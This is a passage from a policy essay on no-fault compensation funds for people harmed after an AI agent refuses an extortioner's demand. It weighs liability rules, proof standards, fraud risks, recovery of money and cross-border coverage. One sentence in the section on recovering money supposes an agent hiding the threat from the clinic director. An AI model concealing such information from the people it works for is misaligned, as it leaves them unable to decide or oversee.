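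Tran's fund would be publicly financed and wouldn't require proof of fault, negligence or a defect. That would help the patients, who may have trouble proving any of these. But it would cover only harm from experiments in a regulatory sandbox, so harm caused by an agent sold on the open market wouldn't qualify. She also leaves open whether victims could still sue.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for safeguards, and no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents, and suggests looking for ways to combine them. Its examples are mostly mistakes, such as an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 on groceries without permission. But an agent that refuses a ransom has done what its developer intended, so a fund for AI "errors" or "malfunctions" would exclude patients harmed after the refusal. A fund for any harm to which an AI agent's decision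 contributed might include them.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even when they were not at fault. The clinic's $2 million loss would hardly count as a catastrophe, but poisoning a city's water would. For threats on that scale, liability without fault would give the threatener the most leverage, because even a developer with excellent safeguards would have to pay for the harm that followed a refusal.

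An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would do the opposite and limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, so it wouldn't apply to the patients or a single hostage.

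A fund for victims of threats that are carried out would need its own definition of who qualifies. Limiting it to refusals by AI would be odd, since patients lose just as much when a human director follows a refusal policy. The fund should also pay when a clinic gives in and the extortioner publishes anyway. Otherwise, a director who paid to protect the patients could leave them without compensation.

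### Proof and false claims

A scheme that requires strict proof can end up paying almost nobody. The vaccine programme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. For other injuries, PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* (2026) explains, claimants must prove the cause themselves. The programme has compensated about half of the claims it has decided. A separate American programme, for treatments and vaccines used in emergencies such as pandemics, generally requires stronger evidence and has a shorter deadline. By June 2026 it had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The programmes cover different products, so the standard of proof probably explains only part of the gap.

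Patients should have to show only that an extortioner made a threat and that their records then appeared online. On the invented figures, a quarter of the publications that follow a refusal would have happened even if the clinic had paid. Paying those patients too is reasonable, because the scheme would otherwise have to guess, in every case, whether a criminal would have kept his word.

Easy proof makes fraud easier, especially for the extortioner, who has the names and personal details of 5,000 people. Each of them would qualify for $400 once he published the records. If he could then collect on 1% of those claims, he would make $20,000, so the scheme would be paying him to carry out his threat.

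British payment firms also expected false claims when reimbursement became compulsory. Frontier Economics found that firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as invented, although a few firms suspected more false claims than they could prove. Those claimants were already bank customers, which made them easier to check. The fund could get similar protection by paying through the clinic, which knows its patients, and only into accounts the patients held before the attack. For hostages, it could pay hospitals directly and require a police report, which would make it harder to profit from a staged kidnapping.

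### Recovering the money

After paying the victims, the fund should take over their claims against the threatener. It will rarely collect anything from an anonymous criminal, but police sometimes seize gangs' money. The fund should never agree to drop a claim in exchange for a promise not to publish, since that would be another way of paying the threatener.

It also shouldn't be able to recover the whole $2 million from the developer, because the developer would then have the same reason to give in as before. If the agent hid the threat from the director, it would be better to impose a large fine that is the same whether or not the extortioner publishes. The fine would be a crude measure of the harm, but the extortioner couldn't offer to reduce it.

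Patients who accept $400 could reasonably give up any claim about the refusal, as long as they can still sue over the security failure that exposed their records. But a hostage with $1 million in losses shouldn't have to give up a lawsuit to get a payment capped at $250,000.

### Victims in other countries

A national scheme may not fit a case in which the developer is American, the clinic British and some of the patients German. It could also redirect threats to targets it doesn't cover. Britain's reimbursement rule doesn't cover payments sent abroad, and reported losses from scams involving such payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase is more than half as large as the fall in the fraud that the rule covers. Frontier Economics thinks some fraud may have shifted to payments abroad, though it couldn't say how much.

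An extortioner has a similar reason to look for patients a fund doesn't cover, because a clinic director is more likely to pay if the patients would get nothing from the fund. Coverage should therefore depend on the clinic rather than on where its patients live. Each country could require developers to contribute to the fund for every clinic they supply there, and the fund could pay all of that clinic's patients, including those who live abroad.
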